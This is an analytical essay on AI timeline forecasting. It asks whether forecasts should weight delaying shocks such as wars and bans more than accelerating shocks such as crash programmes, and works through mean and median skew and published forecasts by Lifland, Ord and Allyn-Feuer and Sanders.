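# Should AI timeline forecasts give more weight to delaying shocks than to accelerating ones?

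## The argument for leaning late

AI timeline forecasts estimate when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as people. Forecasters typically start from a trend, such as the growth of computing power or of scores on tests of AI ability, and extend it until it crosses a threshold. Then they adjust for what the trend leaves out. Some forecasts allow for wars, bans and economic collapse, any of which would delay AGI, but not for events that would speed it up. That could be a bias, or it could be a sensible shortcut if events that speed AI up can't change the date by much.

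Suppose that in December 2026 a forecaster expects AGI in six years, at the end of 2032, if no shock occurs. This date is her baseline. A shock is any event outside her model that changes the pace of AI progress, and a shock that delays AGI is a derailment. Now suppose China invades Taiwan, and most of the world's production of advanced chips stops. AGI might then arrive in 2036 or 2050, and nothing in her model rules out 2150.

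Or suppose there is no war, and early in 2028 the US government starts a crash programme to build AGI. This is a boost, meaning a shock that brings AGI forward. By then less than five years remain until her baseline date, so the programme can't save five years however much money goes into it. It probably can't save four either, because companies need time to build chip factories, power stations and data centres, and long experiments can't be rushed. The physical limit is the shortest time in which AGI could arrive given these constraints. If that limit is three years, AGI arrives in early 2031 at the earliest, and the programme saves at most a little under two years.

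### What forecasters expect as of late 2026

Forecasts vary too widely for six years to be a consensus. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance in November that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for the first general AI system is November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, gives a median of 2038 for "transformative" AI, which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His 80% interval runs from 3 years to 100. The experts who answered in April and May for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave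 a later median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely.

Part of this spread comes from people forecasting different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers that gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The choice of milestone also changes the earliest date that is physically possible. The Forecasting Research Institute counts a system as AGI if it beats a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. One company with enough data centres might achieve that. A milestone that requires AI to do most of the world's work needs far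 more chips and electricity, so its earliest possible date is much later.

### The argument, step by step

The case for giving delays more weight goes like this:

1. A boost can bring AGI forward by no more than the time left before AGI, and physical limits make the possible gain smaller still.
2. A delay has no maximum.
3. Derailments are at least as likely as boosts.
4. So a forecast that allows for shocks should lean late, meaning that it should put AGI later than the baseline does.

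The first half of premise 1 is arithmetic. If AGI is *T* years away on the baseline and can't physically arrive in less than *m* years, a boost that starts today saves at most *T* − *m* years. With *T* = 6 and *m* = 3, that is three years, and a boost that starts later has less time to take effect. But the size of *m* depends on factories, power grids and experiments, and people who agree on the arithmetic can disagree completely about *m*.

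Premise 2 is logically true but easy to overinterpret. The number of coin tosses it takes to get a head has no maximum, for example, but it averages two. A forecast should depend on how long real interruptions tend to last and how likely the very long ones are.

Premise 3 usually goes unstated, and the conclusion doesn't follow without it or something that does the same job. Say a crash programme has a 60% chance of happening and would save two years, while a war has a 5% chance and would cost ten. On average the programme takes 1.2 years off the date and the war adds half a year. The forecast should then move about eight months *earlier*, even though premises 1 and 2 both hold. (Whether the forecaster reports a mean, a median or the odds by a given year also makes a difference.)

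Those numbers are invented, but the possibility is plausible. Metaculus's median forecast for the launch of a Manhattan- or Apollo-style AGI project is February 2028. Forecasters there give only an 11% chance that the group that develops the first AGI will be part of a government project, so they seem to take such a programme seriously without expecting it to get there first. Either way, anyone who relies on premise 3 has to argue for it.

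People can also draw two conclusions from step 4. The strong one is that a forecaster can leave boosts out. The weak one is that boosts count for less than derailments, so she should still estimate them but expect the total to come out on the late side. The strong conclusion holds only if boosts are so rare, or the physical limit is so close to the baseline date, that their contribution is lost in the forecast's general uncertainty, and the four steps fall well short of showing that. A boost with a one in three chance of saving two years moves the average eight months earlier, which is enough to count even if derailments add more.

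The later the baseline, the weaker premise 1 is as a reason for leaving boosts out, unless the forecaster also thinks that the physical limit is very long. Somebody who expects AGI in 2028 loses little accuracy by ignoring boosts, since even an enormous one would save only a year or so. (A baseline that short also leaves little time for a war to break out.) For somebody who expects AGI in 2050, 24 years away, a boost could in principle save nineteen years, longer than either world war lasted, if the physical limit is five years.

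### Where the argument comes from

No AI forecaster appears to have published these steps as a single argument. The version above is a reconstruction that combines a general claim about delays with the methods used in some actual forecasts.

The general claim comes from Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader. His *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles* (2012), a draft chapter of his book *Antifragile*, starts with a flight of about seven hours between London and New York that he had taken for most of his life. He had sometimes landed about twenty minutes early, but never earlier than that. He had also landed two or three hours late, and at least once the journey took more than two days. He argues that travel time can't fall below zero, so almost anything unexpected makes the trip longer. He thinks projects run late mainly for the same structural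 reason, because a three-month project can't finish in no time at all and so errors mostly cause delays. Psychologists had instead blamed the planning fallacy, people's habit of making over-optimistic plans.

This is roughly premises 1 and 2, and it is convincing for flights. But scheduled flight times are already close to the physical minimum. A jet can't cross the Atlantic in three hours, whatever the airline spends. A six-year forecast for AGI might be close to the minimum possible time or far above it, and the comparison with flights doesn't show which.

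Taleb also complicates his own argument by noting that many large projects of the nineteenth century finished on time. Builders put up London's Crystal Palace, a glass hall more than 1,800 feet long, in 1851, within nine months of the project's start. He attributes the change since then to complexity, because modern projects have more parts that depend on one another and so more can go wrong. If he is right, the floor under a project's duration can't explain lateness by itself, since it also applied to nineteenth-century projects. The number and severity of the things that go wrong must explain much of the lateness, which premise 3 covers.

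Among AI forecasts, the practice that the argument would justify is clearest in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, an entry in an essay contest on AI. Their milestone is demanding. AI has to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, with capable robots, at scale, by 2043. They break this into ten conditions, estimate the chance of each given the ones before it, and multiply. Five of the ten are derailments that the world must avoid:

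| Derailment | Chance of avoiding it |
|---|---|
| Regulation by people | 70% |
| Delay caused by early AGIs, for instance by warning against going further | 90% |
| War | 70% |
| Pandemics | 90% |
| Severe depression | 95% |

The probabilities of avoiding the five derailments multiply to about 38%. The other five conditions, which cover software, running costs, robots, chips and power, multiply to about 1.1%, which the derailments reduce to 0.4%. The calculation has no term for an event that would raise the odds, such as a state crash programme. Since every term is a probability that multiplies the rest, adding a condition can only lower the result.

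The second half of premise 1 does give Allyn-Feuer and Sanders something like a defence. They point out that thermal power stations take about four years to build, and nuclear ones about a decade from planning to connection. They add that the chip industry failed to catch up with demand from carmakers within three years, even though anyone who managed it could have earned billions of dollars. They doubt that early AGIs would quickly solve logistical problems that thousands of capable people have worked on for decades. For a milestone that needs millions of robots and a huge stock of chips, this is a serious reason to think that a late date can't move much earlier. It applies poorly to a forecast of the first AGI in a single data centre.

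In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland leans late more mildly, moving his median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032. His main reasons, possible flaws in the model and shortages of training data, are not shocks.

### When faster research counts as a shock

AI now does part of the work of AI research, and progress should speed up as it does more. A shock is by definition something the baseline model leaves out, so this speedup counts as an accelerating shock only if the baseline doesn't already include it.

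Suppose the forecaster who expects AGI in six years got that date by extending a trend that includes no help from AI, and that automated research would shorten the wait to four years. If she builds automation into her model, four years becomes her baseline. If she then also lists "AI starts doing AI research" as a boost and takes off another two years, she counts one process twice, and her forecast is two years too early. She would make the opposite mistake if she kept the simple trend, listed wars and bans as shocks, and left out automation, the largest source of acceleration. Leaving out boosts looks harmless to her, but it makes her date two years too late even before she adds any delay for wars or bans.

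Lifland and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up comes from AI. A trend line through recent results therefore already reflects the effect of automation so far, but not of future automation. One such extrapolation puts the arrival of an AI that makes human AI researchers redundant in July or September 2027. A version of the group's fuller model that includes further automation puts it in February 2027. Some of that gap comes from a different estimate of how skilled today's systems are, so the gap overstates the effect of further automation.

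Forecasters can double-count delays as well as boosts. The AI Futures Project's model already allows for slower growth as chip production, investment and energy run into limits, so anyone who adds a few years to its output for an electricity shortage counts that shortage twice. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say their estimates for chips and power, which range up to chip output growing 85% a year for fifteen years, already include some chance that AI transforms manufacturing. By their account, it would be wrong to add AI-driven manufacturing again as a boost. Their estimates don't include a crash programme, so adding one would not be double counting.

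A process inside the baseline can also run faster than the forecaster expected. Lifland and colleagues had made their previous forecasts less than three months before the November update, and even the most aggressive of those gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes a similar miss. After joining a forecasting panel in August 2025, he predicted that AI would score 97% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, in 2030. It reached 94% by September 2026, which he counts as more than three years early. As premise 1 requires, there was a limit to how early the result could come, but AI got most of the way to that limit without any boost. Benchmark scores don't have to wait for new factories the way AGI might. Still, a forecaster who leans late because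 of wars and bans has accounted only for shocks, not for baseline errors like these.

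## What a one-sided limit does to the mean, the median and the odds by a given year

A forecaster who expects AGI in six years also thinks it could take three years, or fifteen. Her full forecast is a probability distribution over all the dates she thinks possible, and "six years" is one summary of it. A shock can change some summaries far more than others. If she adds a 1% chance of a 3,000-year delay, the mean of her forecast moves thirty years later, but the median, the date by which AGI has an even chance of arriving, moves only about three weeks. So two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about whether the forecast should shift later, if one uses the mean and the other the median.

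### Mean, median and right skew

In an example from Bernhardsson (2019), *Why software projects take longer than you think*, a programmer estimates that a job will take one week, when half a week, one week and two weeks are equally likely. The median, or middle outcome, is one week. The mean, or average, is (½ + 1 + 2) / 3, or about 1.17 weeks. Over hundreds of such jobs the programmer will overrun by about 17% in total, even though the estimate is right for the typical job.

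If the estimate is one week, half a week and two weeks are both off by a factor of two, but the first is half a week early and the second is a full week late. This asymmetry is called right skew. The late tail of the distribution is longer than the early one, so the mean is later than the median.

The 10th percentile of a forecast is the date by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, and the median is the 50th percentile. A forecaster can also express this information as the chance of AGI by a given year.

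For the ratio of actual to estimated time, Bernhardsson proposes a lognormal distribution, and it suits AGI forecasts too. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve. Two numbers fix its shape, the median and the log standard deviation σ, which measures spread as a ratio instead of a number of years. Suppose the forecaster's baseline has a median of 6 years and a σ of 0.7. Since e^0.7 is about 2, she gives AGI roughly a two-thirds chance of arriving within a factor of two of her median, between 3 and 12 years from now. Two standard formulas give the mean and the mode, which is the single most likely time:

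- mean = median × e^(σ²/2) = 6 × e^0.245 ≈ 7.7 years
- mode = median × e^(−σ²) = 6 × e^(−0.49) ≈ 3.7 years

Counting from December 2026, she could truthfully say that AGI is most likely to arrive around August 2030, that it has an even chance of arriving by December 2032, and that its average arrival date is August 2034. All three dates come from the same forecast, which includes no wars or crash programmes.

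People do mix these numbers up. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) criticizes the *Washington Post* for comparing the most likely year in the project's old forecast with a median from its new one. The most likely year had been 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, had moved his median for AGI from 2028 to December 2030, so part of the apparent delay came from switching statistics.

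### Equal in speed, unequal in years

The time until AGI is the remaining work divided by the speed of progress. If AGI is six years away at the current speed, tripling the speed brings it four years closer, to two years, while cutting the speed to a third delays it by twelve years, to eighteen. In general, when AGI is *T* years away, speeding up by a factor of *k* brings it *T*(1 − 1/*k*) years closer, and slowing down by the same factor delays it by *T*(*k* − 1) years, which is *k* times as long.

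As *k* grows, the time saved approaches *T* but never exceeds it, while the delay grows without limit. The argument for leaning towards later dates starts from these two facts, but both would hold even if accelerating and delaying shocks were perfectly balanced and no factory or power station ever limited an acceleration. They arise because the shocks change the speed of progress but are measured in years, and the time needed for a given amount of progress is inversely proportional to its speed.

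Now add balanced shocks to the forecaster's baseline. She gives a 20% chance to a derailment that triples the time to AGI, a 20% chance to a boost that cuts it to a third, and a 60% chance to no shock. (These chances are invented, and a real forecast would have to argue for them.) The mean is easy to work out, because each shock multiplies the baseline mean of 7.67 years:

7.67 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.2 × ⅓) ≈ 9.7 years

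The derailment adds about three years to the mean and the boost takes off only one, so the mean moves two years later.

The median stays at six years because the two shocks move equal amounts of probability across year six in opposite directions. How far past year six the probability moves makes no difference. A derailment has a 20% chance, and it pushes AGI past year six if AGI would otherwise have arrived between years two and six. The baseline gives that a 44% chance, so the derailment moves 8.8 percentage points of probability from before year six to after it. The boost brings AGI forward across year six if it would otherwise have arrived between years six and eighteen. That also has a 44% chance, so the boost moves 8.8 points back.

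These shocks should therefore move a forecaster's published mean two years later but leave a published median unchanged. If she enters both kinds of shock as changes in speed, the right skew appears without a special rule for derailments. Leaving out the boost because it "can't save much" would count that limit twice, since the calculation already includes it.

Kokotajlo made this kind of balanced adjustment in December 2025. According to the AI Futures Project, he kept his model's median but widened the distribution in both directions. He gave more probability to dramatic change within a year and to no AGI by 2050, raising the latter to 6%.

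### A limited boost and an unlimited delay

The case for giving delays more weight is stronger if physical limits prevent large boosts. Suppose a crash programme can make progress at most 1.5 times as fast, which would shorten a six-year wait to four years. The table compares that assumption with balanced shocks and with leaving the boost out. Leaving it out moves its 20% probability to "no shock".

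| What the forecaster assumes | Median (years) | Mean (years) | AGI within 3 years | AGI within 10 years | AGI within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shocks | 6.0 | 7.7 | 16% | 77% | 96% |
| 20% delay (time × 3), 20% boost (3 times faster) | 6.0 | 9.7 | 24% | 70% | 89% |
| 20% delay (time × 3), 20% boost (1.5 times faster) | 6.6 | 10.2 | 17% | 68% | 88% |
| 20% delay (time × 3), no boost | 7.2 | 10.7 | 13% | 65% | 88% |
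| 20% permanent delay, no boost | 7.5 | infinite | 13% | 61% | 77% |

With the limit in place, her median should shift about seven months later. If she leaves the boost out, it shifts fourteen months later, twice as much as her assumptions justify. A limited boost still adds 4.4 percentage points to the probability of arrival by year six, half as much as the threefold boost did.

Limiting boosts also raises her median more than leaving delays unlimited. Starting from the balanced case, if she makes the derailment permanent and keeps the threefold boost, the median rises only from 6.0 to 6.2 years. If she keeps the threefold delay and limits the boost to 1.5 times, it rises to 6.6. Tripling the time already pushes AGI past year six in most of the cases where it would have come earlier, so a longer delay pushes few more past it. The median is therefore almost the same whether a ban or war lasts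 twelve years or forever, though people who lean late often point to ones that could last for generations.

Physical limits might also set a minimum time instead of a maximum speed. Suppose no boost can bring AGI sooner than three years from now. In many cases where the threefold boost would have produced AGI earlier, it then arrives in year three. That is still before year six, so the median doesn't change, but the mean rises by about two months. The median depends on whether a crash programme could cut a ten-year wait to five years, but not on whether it could cut a six-year wait to one year or only to four, since both fall before year six.

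A minimum time also has to be consistent with the baseline. This forecaster gives AGI a 16% chance of arriving within three years even without a boost, so she can't believe that three years is the physical minimum. If she comes to believe it, she has to remove those early dates from her baseline before she considers shocks.

So far the shocks have started immediately. If both threefold shocks instead start two years from now, they change only the time remaining after that. The slowdown can then push AGI past year six only if it would otherwise have arrived between about year 3.3 and year six, which has a 30% chance on the baseline. The boost can bring AGI forward to before year six if it would otherwise have arrived between years six and fourteen, which has a 39% chance. The median falls slightly, to 5.8 years. Starting later gives the boost less time to work with, and it also limits the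 slowdown, because AGI may arrive before the slowdown has done much.

### When AGI might never arrive

In the last row of the table the mean is infinite. *What do you mean by a two-year AGI timeline*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, points out that any probability of AGI never arriving, for instance because of an indefinite ban, makes the mean infinite or undefined. A 0.01% chance is enough. Someone who forecasts later dates because delays have no maximum, and who reports a mean, has no stable figure to settle on.

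The post suggests a conditional mean instead, which averages only over cases where AGI does arrive. This mean is finite, but it is misleading here because a worse derailment can make the forecast look earlier. With a 20% chance of a threefold delay and no boost, the mean is 10.7 years. If the delay becomes permanent, those cases drop out of the average and the conditional mean falls to 7.7 years, the same as with no shocks. Anyone who reports a conditional mean therefore also has to report the chance that AGI never arrives.

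The median is much less sensitive than the mean. Adding a 5% chance of "never" to the baseline alone moves the median from 6.0 to 6.3 years, and a 20% chance moves it to 7.5. A 40% chance moves it to 11.8 years, and at 50% there is no finite median.

The same arithmetic applies to the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Their median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, but they give a 20% chance that it doesn't. Their overall median is the date with a 62.5% chance on that assumption, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. That date is about 2057, halfway between their 50% date of 2050 and their 75% date of 2065. The estimate is rough because it combines the median answers to separate questions, but it shows that the assumption alone can make the median about seven years earlier.

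### Counting the late tail twice

The six-year baseline already has a long late tail, so adding a derailment is correct only if that tail reflects other causes of delay. Suppose the forecaster chose her σ of 0.7 from how far past technology forecasts missed. Some of those technologies were late because of wars, recessions or lost funding, so her tail already includes such events. If she then adds a 20% chance of a threefold delay, her median rises from 6.0 to 7.2 years, her mean from 7.7 to 10.7, and her 90th percentile from 14.7 to 22.3. These increases are entirely error if the tail already accounted for the whole derailment.

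The error can be large. On their own, a 20% chance of tripling the time and a 20% chance of cutting it to a third have a log standard deviation of 0.69, almost the same as that of her baseline. If past forecasts missed because of shocks like these, the shocks would explain nearly all of the baseline's spread, with almost none left for other uncertainty. To model shocks separately, she first has to estimate how wide her forecast would be without them.

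Published models have long late tails even when they exclude derailments. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) predicted when an AI company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The forecast assumed no large catastrophes, deliberate slowdown or serious supply chain disruption. In the more complex of its two models, Lifland's median was December 2028, with an 80% interval from December 2025 to beyond 2050. The interval extends three years before the median and more than twenty-one years after it.

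Much of this skew comes from the inputs and doesn't involve shocks. For instance, Lifland estimated that AI would need 6 months of progress to learn to work without outside feedback on its results, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. Lifland and Jurkovic treat the estimate as lognormal, so both ends of the range differ from 6 by the same ratio, but the early end is about 5 months away and the late end is 39 months away.

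Lifland and Jurkovic also halve the growth rate of computing power from 2029, as they expect companies to struggle to keep increasing their investment. This stretches the right tail further, because a given amount of remaining work takes more years at a slower pace. The AI Futures Project likewise told a reader of its later model that uncertainty spreads over more years in the right tail partly because growth in computing power and staff slows. Adding a separate delay for slowing investment would therefore mostly count the same slowdown twice, but adding one for a war that cuts off chip supplies would not, since Lifland and Jurkovic assume no such disruption.

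Comparing the ratios between a forecast's percentiles gives a rough check on what its tail might contain. In a lognormal distribution, the ratio of the 90th percentile to the median equals the ratio of the median to the 10th percentile. The AI Futures Project gives Lifland's final view in December 2025, for an AI that can take over all of a company's coding, as mid-2027, mid-2032 and 2085 for those three percentiles. These dates are 1.5, 6.5 and 59 years from the forecast, so the median is about four times the 10th percentile, but the 90th is nine times the median. A lognormal with the same 10th percentile and median would have its 90th percentile around 2054. Ord's forecast for transformative AI, in his Forethought essay, has a similar shape, at about 3, 12 and 100 years.

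Both forecasts are therefore skewed further toward late dates than balanced changes in speed would make them. The check can't show why. The reason might be slower investment, doubts about the model or an allowance for bans. Even the people who make a forecast may not have settled what it allows for. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, acknowledges that its earlier documents implied an allowance for non-technical slowdowns, while some of its forecasters assumed the opposite. A reader who wanted to adjust those earlier numbers for derailments couldn't tell whether the numbers already included them.

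### Which number for which decision

Even a perfect forecaster can't choose a single best date until she knows how her errors will be scored. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) illustrates this with a simulated asset whose daily value is usually small and occasionally very large. A forecaster who knows exactly how the simulation works and predicts the true mean every day has an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a forecaster who knows nothing and always predicts 0.05. The median minimizes this kind of error, and here it was less than half the mean. Predicting the median would have lowered the first forecaster's error to 0.86.

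The mean gives the lowest average squared error, which gives big misses extra weight, and the median gives the lowest average absolute error. So in the balanced case the forecaster should say 9.7 years if the judges square her errors and 6 years if they count the years she was off.

Outside forecasting contests, the case for using the mean is strongest when a cost builds up every year. If a charity spends $1 million a year until AGI arrives, its expected bill is $1 million times the mean, or $9.7 million in the balanced case. If it budgeted for the median, it would have $6 million and an even chance of running out. Long delays cost this charity more than short ones, so it should plan for a later date than the median.

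But a chance of "never" makes the expected bill infinite, so the charity has to pick an end date. With a 20% chance of a permanent delay and no boost, the mean length of spending is about 12 years if the charity stops after 30 years at the latest, and about 16 if it stops after 50. Half or more of each figure comes from the 20% of cases where AGI never arrives, and the size of that part depends mainly on the end date.

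Someone planning around a deadline needs the probability that AI will arrive by that date. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real influence, and that there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will come sooner, making the book too late. Whether AI might take thirty years or a century doesn't matter here, because the book would be in time either way.

*AGI x-risk timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the headline forecast for safety preparations should be the date by which there is a 10% chance of AGI, because the possible harm is so large. Gneiting shows that a percentile is the best forecast when errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. The 10th percentile is the right target if being a year too late is nine times as bad as being a year too early. Someone who thinks the ratio is higher should prepare for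 an earlier date.

Leaving out boosts harms this kind of planner most. With balanced threefold shocks, the 10% date is 1.7 years away, in August 2028. Without the boost, it is 2.7 years away, whether the derailment triples the time or lasts forever. Even a boost limited to 1.5 times brings the date forward by several months, to about 2.4 years away.

Other planners worry that AGI will arrive after their money runs out. Suppose a foundation wants to be 90% confident that it can fund a programme until AGI arrives. With balanced shocks it needs 21.6 years of funding, or 22.3 if it ignores the boost. This difference is too small to matter, so the foundation can leave boosts out and concentrate on how likely long delays are. If there is a 20% chance that AGI never arrives, no finite fund gives it 90% confidence.

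Many decisions depend on more than a single date. Ord turns Kokotajlo's distribution into a 28% chance of transformative AI in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after and 24% later than that. Planning only for the most likely term would ignore 65% of the probability. *Timelines to what*, an essay that weighs further study against starting a policy career, also uses four-year periods and proposes weighting each by the importance of the decisions people will make in it. This weighting could favour the years before AGI or the years after it, so it doesn't automatically favour later periods.

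Some people should plan mainly for a delay because their work can matter only if there is one. *When you plan according to your AI timelines* puts the chance above 80% that, if people succeed in building AGI with the goals they intended, they will first have gained at least five extra years, for instance by agreeing to wait. In the worked example, a researcher's work can succeed only if progress slows to a third of its speed. The median in those cases is 18 years, so she should plan for 18 even though the overall median is six. She should still give six years as her median forecast for AGI.

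## How published forecasts treat interruptions and boosts

Before adjusting a published date for wars or crash programmes, a reader needs to know how the forecaster has already accounted for them. Some forecasters assume that no derailment will happen. Others estimate the chance of avoiding each derailment and multiply those chances together. Others run a model without shocks and then adjust its output by judgment. Several well-known forecasts give later dates than the models they are based on, mostly because the forecasters distrusted the models and only in small part because of possible wars or bans.

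### Assuming that nothing interrupts progress

The forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic published in April 2025 alongside the scenario *AI 2027* is conditional on certain events not happening. Every event it excludes, such as a catastrophe, a deliberate slowdown or a supply chain disruption, would delay AI. The forecast doesn't exclude a crash programme, but neither of its two models includes one, so in practice the models omit both delaying and accelerating shocks.

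Leaving out derailments makes a forecast earlier rather than later. The risk is that a reader converting the result into real-world odds will add back only the listed events, which are all delays. Her forecast would then ignore boosts, even though nobody has argued that boosts are negligible.

Their two models forecast when an AI company will have a superhuman coder. One extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete. The other estimates when AI will reach top scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, then adds time for the further skills that real work at an AI company requires. Forecasters from the firm FutureSearch used only the RE-Bench model. Everyone then gave an all-things-considered forecast, which adjusts for what the models omit. The table gives medians, with 80% intervals in brackets.

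| Forecaster | Task-length model | RE-Bench model | All things considered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2027 (2025 to 2039) | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) |
| Jurkovic | 2027 (2025 to 2033) | 2027 (2025 to 2044) | 2028 (2026 to 2040) |
| FutureSearch | none | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

The final medians are one to three years later than the models' medians. Lifland and Jurkovic say the final forecasts account for geopolitics and macroeconomics, but this is hard to reconcile with the assumption at the top of the same document, which rules out supply chain disruptions. A war over Taiwan, for example, is a geopolitical event that would disrupt supply chains.

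The assumption may cover only the models. The AI Futures Project supported that reading in January 2026, when it defined its all-things-considered forecasts as forecasts of what will happen in the world. In that case, the extra one to three years has to account for every possible war and ban as well as every doubt about the modelling. Alternatively, the final forecasts may allow only for smaller events, such as a trade dispute or a mild recession, in which case the extra years include no major shock.

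According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland chose a later median because the model might rest on confused reasoning, use a poor framework or miss important factors, and because other forecasting methods gave later dates. These reasons concern the modelling, and only the missing factors could include a war.

Lifland's doubts about the model soon proved right. In May 2025 he corrected both models, mainly to better account for diminishing returns to software research. The median of the RE-Bench model, which he trusted more, moved from December 2028 to March 2030, the year he had already picked by judgment. In December the team disclosed a coding error that had overstated how much AI would speed up research along the way, shifting the model's median by about nine months. Lifland's corrections closed most of the gap between the model and his final view, leaving little for wars or regulation to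 explain.

### Multiplying the chances of avoiding each derailment

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did estimate the probability of derailments, though for a much more demanding milestone, to be reached by 2043. They put the chance of avoiding derailment at 38% by combining five estimates, some of which rest on much more evidence than others.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders base their war estimate partly on six forecasters with strong track records, who gave a 14% chance of a deadly conflict between China and Taiwan within five years. They extend this to 36% over fifteen years, then settle on a 40% chance of a severe war by 2042, partly because they think a country close to AGI would give its rivals a reason to attack. They give such a war a 75% chance of pushing the milestone past the deadline. The chance of derailment by war is therefore 0.4 × 0.75 = 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of avoiding it.

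They start from a depression risk of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and assume that half of depressions would cause a long enough delay. They allow 5% for natural pandemics and 5% for engineered ones. They describe their figures for regulation and AI-caused delay as guesses.

All these percentages are chances of missing a deadline, so a three-year interruption that causes a miss counts as much as a permanent one. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect that if the milestone arrives by 2043, it will probably arrive in the last five years, so a short interruption could be enough to cause a miss. Their calculation does not depend on the idea that delays have no maximum. They also advise readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to use substantially lower derailment risks. If the yearly risk is constant, their 62% chance of derailment over twenty years falls to about 25% over six.

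Derailments also affect the final estimate much less than readers might expect from a 62% risk. Removing them all would raise it only from 0.4% to 1.1%. Increasing one of the other five estimates, the chance that AI becomes cheap enough to run, from 16% to 50% would raise the final estimate to 1.2%. For someone who thought the other conditions were together 80% likely, the same derailments would lower the final estimate by fifty percentage points, to 30%.

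#### Whether the chances fit together

In a chain of multiplied probabilities, each one has to assume that the earlier conditions have come true. Critics objected that the derailment estimates don't do this. One of the earlier conditions is a massive expansion of chip production, and with so many new factories being built, Taiwan would probably matter less than it does now. Heavy regulation would probably slow both research and factory-building, so a world where both have succeeded has probably avoided it. Derailments would also have almost no time to happen after the first five conditions are met. If those conditions have only a 1% chance of coming true by 2043, then even if they do, it will most likely be just before the deadline.

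Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the derailments come before the milestone. They first estimate how likely the world would be to reach the milestone if nothing interrupted it, and then how likely something is to interrupt a world on that path. This answers the timing problem and most of the point about regulation, since a ban in 2030 could stop a world that would otherwise have succeeded. It doesn't answer the point about Taiwan, and they conceded that they may have relied too much on where the factories are today, but removing all risk from war would raise their result only from 0.4% to 0.6%.

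#### What happens when boosts go in

The missing boosts make a much bigger difference. Let *p* be the chance that the world is on track to reach the milestone by the deadline without any shock, *a* the chance that nothing derails a world that is on track, and *b* the chance that a boost rescues a world that isn't. Then:

chance of arrival by the deadline = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

Derailments lower the forecast probability by *p*(1 − *a*), and boosts raise it by (1 − *p*)*b*. With *p* at 1.1% and *a* at 38%, the reduction is less than 0.7 percentage points. A boost would therefore cancel all five derailments if it had about a 0.7% chance of putting an off-track world on track.

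One critic proposed three boosts as counterparts to the derailments: an international race to AGI, an expensive early AGI that makes crucial scientific breakthroughs, and an economic boom that greatly increases investment in AI. If each has a 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on track, the forecast probability rises from 0.4% to between 14% and 15%. If each has a 1% chance, it is still above 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders accepted that they had given these scenarios no explicit probability, that including them was reasonable, and that doing so leads to much higher numbers.

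Five per cent each looks too high. A world that is going to miss the date may miss it by decades, so speeding it up enough is harder than delaying a world that would barely have met it. The estimates for chips and power also already include an allowance for AI-driven manufacturing, which overlaps with the breakthrough scenario. But 0.7% in total is a low threshold.

Under the formula, the balance also depends on which deadline the forecaster picks. If the baseline gives an 80% chance of AGI by some year, boosts can add at most 20 percentage points and derailments can remove up to 80. If the baseline gives 1%, derailments can remove at most 1 point, while boosts can add up to 99. The case for leaving out boosts is therefore weakest for forecasts like Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's, where the milestone looks very unlikely by the chosen date.

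### Adjusting a model's output by judgment

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its earlier models with the AI Futures Model, and its forecasters again adjusted the output by hand. Lifland moved the date for full coding automation, which the project calls an "automated coder", later than the model's output, mainly to allow for model errors and data shortages. He did so partly because his previous adjustment toward later dates had worked out well. He made a smaller allowance for unknown mistakes this time because the team had tested the new model more thoroughly.

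Lifland adjusted the model's AGI forecast in the other direction. The AI Futures Project's nearest equivalent to AGI is "top-human-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As of January 2026, according to the project, Lifland's final median for this was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's. The model leaves out the help that AI could give to chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Lifland grants that these respond more slowly than software research, but he thinks a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference.

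So the same forecaster adjusted the same model's forecasts later for automated coding and earlier for AGI. AI-driven chip production is an acceleration outside the baseline, though not a sudden one like a crash programme, and he judged that it outweighed his general reasons for caution. If he had adjusted only for delays, his AGI median would have been later than the model's.

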